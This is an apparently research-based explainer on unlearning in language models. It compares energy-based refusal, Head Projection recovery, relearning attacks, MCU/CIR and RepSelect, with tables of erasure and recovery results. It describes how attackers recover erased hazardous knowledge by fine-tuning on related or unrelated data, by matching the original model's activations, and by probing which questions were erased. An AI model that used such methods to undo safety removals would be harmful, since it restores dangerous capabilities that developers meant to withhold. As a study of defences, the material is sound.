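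Avoiding refusals doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues, who studied how to tell unlearned models from the originals, found that a 34-billion-parameter model treated with RMU often gave incoherent replies to questions about the hazardous material. A simple fluency score clearly separated its replies from the original model's over 3,000 such questions, though the two models' scores looked the same on 3,000 general questions.

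### Deleting the knowledge, then refusing

Distinguishable Deletion, introduced by Yang and colleagues in May 2026, trains a model to give forgotten questions high energy. The model then refuses any question whose energy passes a threshold. The energy E is −log Σⱼ exp(vⱼ), where the vⱼ are the logits. In the four-token example, with logits of 5, 3, 0 and −1, E is −5.13.

Yang and colleagues interpret high energy as a sign that the model is choosing words more or less at random.

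Training needs a target energy for each prompt, and the method takes it from the original model's own logits. The lower half of the logits gives the target for a forgotten prompt, m_f, and the upper half gives the target for a retained one, m_r. With the four tokens above, m_f is −0.31 and m_r is −5.13. The loss is

L = L_retain + λ · L_energy

L_energy = mean of max(0, m_f − E)² over the forget set + mean of max(0, E − m_r)² over the retain set

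For the Seville prompt, the first term starts at (−0.31 + 5.13)², or about 23, and reaches zero when the energy rises to −0.31.

The system writes a reply to each question, computes the energy at each token and averages the five highest values. If that average is above a threshold halfway between the two kinds of target, the system replaces the reply with a refusal. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average energy was −12.1 for forgotten questions and −29.2 for retained ones, with the threshold at −20.6. No question from either group fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

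A model can reach high energy and zero forgetting loss without forgetting the fact. Subtracting 4.82 from all four logits would raise the energy to −0.31 and bring the loss to zero, but "Spain" would still have a probability of 87.4%, because subtracting the same amount from every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

In practice the training did more than that. On TOFU, the 3-billion-parameter model gave reworded versions of the erased answers a probability of 0.3%. Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a test that IDK+AP failed badly, fell from 64.6% to 25.7%, which is close to chance.

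The next table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 10% of TOFU. Each score is out of 10.

| Method | Erasure | Retention | Quality of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.1 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 6.1 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| NPO | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| RMU | 6.9 | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Distinguishable Deletion | 9.6 | 7.4 | 8.7 |

The results in the first two columns are impressive. The third column favours methods that refuse, because the judge model, GPT-4o, is instructed to give replies that aren't refusals at most 3 points out of 10 for relevance. Refusals that mention the question get the most points, and the method's stock refusals quote it in full.

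The system also recognised every forgotten TOFU question, even when the prompt was designed to stop the model from refusing. A simpler approach, putting examples of refusals in the prompt, recognised 78% of them before such an attack and 31% after. Yang and colleagues tested prompts, translation into French and further training, but didn't try to read the answers from the middle layers.

The method has drawbacks. On a 1-billion-parameter model, it needed 38.6 GB of memory and 42 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 25.3 GB and 22 seconds for gradient difference. DPO used less memory but took 59 seconds. The method also needs a retain set, and its results depend on the temperature used to compute the energy. Halving that temperature cut a measure of retained knowledge from 0.93 to 0.54.

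Other abilities suffered on the harder benchmarks. After the model forgot material from the Harry Potter books, its score on retained questions fell from 67 to 50. In a similar test on BBC news, the score fell from 54 to 39. Both results were the best among the methods compared. On MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, Zephyr fell from 58.5% to 52.6%. That beat the 49.4% for RMU in the same study, but Gu and colleagues measured 57.5% for their copy of Zephyr treated with RMU, so the study's RMU baseline may have been poorly tuned.

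The stock refusals cite copyright, privacy or policy. When asked which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the model replied that it couldn't comment "due to usage restrictions". The reply suggests that the model is withholding an answer that training has largely removed, which is the reverse of the problem with masked knowledge. The system also separates forgotten questions from retained ones so cleanly that anyone who can send it prompts may be able to tell which questions the developer erased. The study of recovered questions didn't include this method.

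## Whether the erasure survives further training and access to the weights

Most of the tests described so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Someone who has the weights can also train the model further, which may cause what researchers call relearning, where an erased fact returns even if the new training data never mentions it.

In an earlier example, "Spain" was 6 points ahead of its nearest rival at layer 20, and the later layers lowered it by 9. Suppose further training on another subject weakens that suppression by 40%. The later layers then lower "Spain" by only 5.4 points, so it is the top answer again. The fact returns even though the new training taught the model nothing about Seville, because the erasure had only suppressed the old knowledge.

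The risk is greatest for released weights, because anyone can train the model further. A company that keeps its weights private controls who can do this, though some companies give up part of that control by selling fine-tuning as a service. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, cite earlier evidence that training on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo an erasure by accident.

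If a developer has already released the original weights, an attacker can also compare them with the edited weights, and the difference can reveal what the developer edited. A developer who publishes only the edited version avoids this problem.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

The image-and-text study by Patil and colleagues compares the objectives most directly. After erasing a fact from LLaVA-1.5, they fine-tuned the model on random, unrelated data and repeated the Head Projection attack with 20 candidates. The last column below gives the net rise in recovered answers as a share of the answers the attack missed before this fine-tuning.

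| Objective | Recovered before | Recovered after | Rise in points | Relative rise | Share of hidden answers exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact erasure | 30.0% | 41.2% | 11.2 | 37% | 16% |
| Fact erasure with rewordings | 15.9% | 22.9% | 7.0 | 44% | 8% |
| Empty response | 77.7% | 81.7% | 4.0 | 5% | 18% |
| Error injection | 42.3% | 46.8% | 4.5 | 11% | 8% |
| Maximum entropy | 18.5% | 25.3% | 6.8 | 37% | 8% |
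| Head-projection defence | 3.6% | 12.1% | 8.5 | 236% | 9% |

Recovery rose for every objective after further training, and their ranking stayed the same. Which objective resisted further training best depends on the measure. The empty response had the smallest rise, both in percentage points and in proportion, but only because the attack could already recover most of the answers. Further training exposed 18% of the few answers that were still hidden, the largest share in the table. The head-projection defence had the largest proportional rise because its recovery rate started so low.

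For a developer about to release a model, the share of answers recoverable after fine-tuning matters more than any of these changes. That share is still much lower for the head-projection defence (12.1%) than for fact erasure (41.2%) or the empty response (81.7%).

The 12.1% figure may be wrong, because another table in the same paper gives 5.2% for what appears to be the same edit, and the other figures for that edit match. If 5.2% is right, the relative rise is 44%, similar to the rises for the other defences. The rises for the empty response and error injection are also small enough to be due to chance on a test set of 500 examples.

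The published results after fine-tuning cover only Head Projection. They show that the answers became easier to read from the model's layers, not that the model gives them again when asked.

### Recovering facts the attacker doesn't have

An attacker could also train the model on material related to the erased facts. This attack is harder to test fairly, because if the new training data contains the sentence "Seville is in Spain", a model that then answers "Spain" may have recovered the erased fact or learned it from the new data.

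Deeb and Roger solved this problem in 2024, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They erased a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose the facts so that knowing some would be little help in guessing the others. One of their datasets, for example, pairs twentieth-century events with their years. If the model can answer the held-out questions after fine-tuning, those facts must have remained in the weights after the erasure.

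This attack recovered 88% of the models' accuracy before unlearning when used against the unlearning methods of the time. A model that once answered 60% of the held-out questions correctly would get back to about 53%. But with four options, guessing would get 25% right, which already counts as recovering 42% of that model's original accuracy.

Deeb and Roger also warned that an erasure may look more robust than it is when researchers test it on facts they first taught the model by fine-tuning. For this reason, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) leaves out TOFU and MUSE, another common benchmark.

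### Why some changes are easy to reverse

Two papers from 2026 give similar explanations of relearning. Xiao and colleagues recorded the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the text to be forgotten, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these activations varied. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

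For each direction v, they measured how much of the change made by unlearning the attack reversed:

recovery = ⟨h_u − h_r, v⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v⟩

Here h_o is the activation in the original model, h_u the activation after unlearning and h_r the activation after relearning. If unlearning lowers the activation along v from 10 to 2 and relearning raises it to 9, recovery is (2 − 9) / (2 − 10), or 88%.

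Unlearning had mostly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there but much less along the minor directions. This is probably because dominant directions carry what the forgotten texts have in common, such as their topic and typical wording, while minor directions carry details of particular texts. An attacker's related texts share the common features, so training on them reverses the change along the dominant directions.

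In a simplified linear model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, recovery is 95%. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it is 3%. The formula alone would let a patient attacker recover everything eventually. Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't happen in practice, because the training signals along minor directions differ from text to text and tend to cancel out.

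Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the average activation and the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mainly on the minor directions. MCU was combined with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking trains each MLP's output to be at right angles to its original output. Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) filters dominant directions out of the weight updates.

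The tests followed Deeb and Roger's design, with 80% of the facts available to the attacker and 20% held out. The table shows the average probability the model gives the right option after unlearning and after relearning. The last column shows the range of scores on MMLU, the general exam, across the three unlearned models.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years of events | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
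| Before unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% → 57.0% | 29.0% → 69.0% | 46.1% → 64.0% | 56–64% |
| NPO | 23.9% → 57.1% | 25.9% → 66.7% | 27.9% → 63.4% | 52–61% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 46–57% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% | 59–62% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% | 65% |
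| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% | 64–65% |

After gradient ascent and NPO, relearning restored nearly all the lost accuracy, and accuracy on biology rose above its original level. With the full combination, accuracy stayed within about 7 points of guessing on all three sets, and MMLU scores barely fell.

Most of that gain comes from CIR. On cybersecurity, accuracy after relearning was 55.8% with MLP Breaking alone, 52.0% with MCU added and 37.2% with CIR added instead. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model so that small weight changes matter less, was a better addition to CIR than MCU on cybersecurity (28.5% against 31.6%), but MCU did better on the other two sets.

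The explanation has better support than the claim that MCU is the best way to use it. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middling or random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy after relearning on cybersecurity was about 37%, no better than with CIR alone. MCU lowered accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology, even when the models being compared had almost equal accuracy before the attack.

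In a harsher test, the attacker also had the original model and trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations. Accuracy on cybersecurity questions rose to 58.6% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent and to 28.7% for the model unlearned with the full combination. This is a useful stress test, although a real attacker with the original model could ask it the questions directly.

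None of the models in these experiments had refusal training.

### RepSelect

*RepSelect* shares two authors with the earlier work on CIR, so this second account isn't fully independent of the first. Within the leading directions of the weight updates it analysed, the 50 strongest held 34% of a fine-tuning attacker's update and 33–41% of the updates that existing unlearning methods make. An attacker can undo these methods quickly because the attack and the unlearning change the same part of the model.

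RepSelect avoids that part. It first trains a temporary add-on that brings out the unwanted knowledge, then adds up the weight changes that would suppress it over the whole forget set. A matrix decomposition splits the total into directions, each with a singular value λᵢ that measures its strength. Before applying the update, the method multiplies the part along each of the 512 strongest directions by

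(λ_min / λᵢ)²

where λ_min is the smallest of the 512 values. The ratio is squared because the method applies it twice, once to the input side of each weight matrix and once to the output side. With values of 50, 10 and 1, the multipliers would be 0.0004, 0.01 and 1. The update therefore keeps its weak, specific directions and loses most of its strong, shared ones. Only 6% of it falls in the top 50.

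Sondej and colleagues tested the method on three models and five sets of material. They stopped every method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a fixed small amount. The next table shows the average probability per token of the correct answers to held-out questions on hazardous biology, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Change made after unlearning | No unlearning | NPO | RepSelect |
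|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Training on other hazardous biology facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Training on ordinary biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Training on unrelated text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

Only training on related facts made much difference to RepSelect. Training on unrelated text had no effect on either method, which seems to conflict with the LLaVA results. But Sondej and colleagues measured the final output, while Patil and colleagues read the middle layers, where an answer can become more visible without reaching the output.

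The cost was small. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.0% to 63.8%, and the losses on the other two models were similar.

*RepSelect* reports that its reduction in answer probability after relearning was 4 to 40 times that of the best competing method. Part of this difference comes from the tight limit on side effects, under which NPO had barely erased anything before the attack began. But the competing methods left the answer probability above 11% after relearning at every limit tested, while RepSelect left it at 7.7% under the strictest limit and 0.5% under the loosest. Reaching 0.5% involved a large drop in MMLU accuracy in this experiment, from 71% to 49%.

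The gap also narrows when the model writes its own answers. At the worst point of the attack, 16.9% of the words in the correct answers appeared in RepSelect's output, compared with 25.2% for NPO and 28.3% without unlearning. Some of that overlap must come from common words, so it is hard to say how much knowledge it represents.

RepSelect removed a tendency much less effectively than it removed facts. After relearning, the model's probability per token on answers that encourage cruelty to animals was only 13% below the untreated model's. Sondej and colleagues argue that the reductions multiply, so a 50-token answer keeps about 0.1% of its original probability. This calculation covers only one exact wording, and the model could give the same advice in many others.

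Sondej and colleagues did not use refusal training, and none of the five methods they compared with RepSelect trains a model to refuse.

### Training on the forgotten text itself

Yang and colleagues tested Distinguishable Deletion, which combines high energy on forgotten questions with a refusal threshold, by training the treated model on the forgotten data for one pass. On the Harry Potter books, the score for reproducing passages rose from 0 to 13.2, compared with 99.6 before unlearning. The score for answering questions rose from 0 to 15.7, compared with 58.3 before unlearning.

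Models treated with the other methods relearned much more. Gradient difference also started from 0 on both measures, but rose to 36.4 on passages and 43.0 on questions. NPO rose from 10.4 to 68.6 on passages and from 12.9 to 46.1 on questions. Distinguishable Deletion resisted relearning better, but it also weakened other abilities. As mentioned earlier, its score on retained questions fell from 67 to 50.

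The team reports relearning results on TOFU only for its own method. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, relearning raised the probability of reworded answers from 1.0% to 7.2% when the model had to forget 5% of the data, and from 0.3% to 2.7% when it had to forget 10%.

Because the attacker in this test trains on the answers, the results measure how quickly the model can relearn the material, not how much of it remained. A model that had never read the books would also learn something from one pass, and the comparison lacks that control, which the earlier experiment with English and Korean had. TOFU and MUSE also have the weakness that Deeb and Roger identified, because their models learn the material by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning it.

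The study's relearning results for the books don't include DPO, the method trained on refusals in its other comparisons. The LLaVA experiment, where the replacement was a fixed string, is therefore the only one of these tests that further trains a model taught to give an uninformative reply and compares it with models trained on the other objectives.

### One fact or a whole subject

The LLaVA experiment erased one fact at a time, whereas the 2026 experiments erased hundreds of facts together, or whole books, and then trained the models on related or identical material. We therefore can't use the 2026 figures to estimate how likely a single edited fact is to return. The closest test is in *RepSelect*, which used a set of passages about ten famous people, but the method removed everything about all ten at once.

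If a developer erases only the fact that Seville is in Spain, an attacker who wants to recover it has no other erased facts to train on. The attacker could train the model on facts about Valencia and Granada, but the model can already recall those, so this training might change it very little.

A small experiment in *RepSelect* suggests that such training could still matter. It compared the weight change that would erase "The capital of France is Paris" from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with the changes that would erase other facts. The overlap in direction was as high as 84% for other capitals, but 7% to 10% for facts of a different kind, such as what water contains. Most of an update meant for one capital therefore acts on something that capitals share. This would explain why erasing a fact harms its neighbours, and it means that training on the neighbours could push the model back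 towards the erased answer. The experiment only compared directions and didn't train the model, so it doesn't show that the answer would return.

Filtering helped with the first problem. The researchers used the Rome fact to find rows and columns of a weight matrix that capitals share, and left these out of the update for Paris. Relative to the effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact, the harm to the Madrid fact fell from 33% to 5%.

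RepSelect's main version would be hard to apply to a single fact, since one short prompt has too few tokens to identify which directions are shared. Sondej and colleagues now recommend a version that finds these directions in the retain set instead. A developer erasing the Seville fact could use prompts about other cities as the retain set, then fine-tune the model on different cities to test whether it answers "Spain" again.
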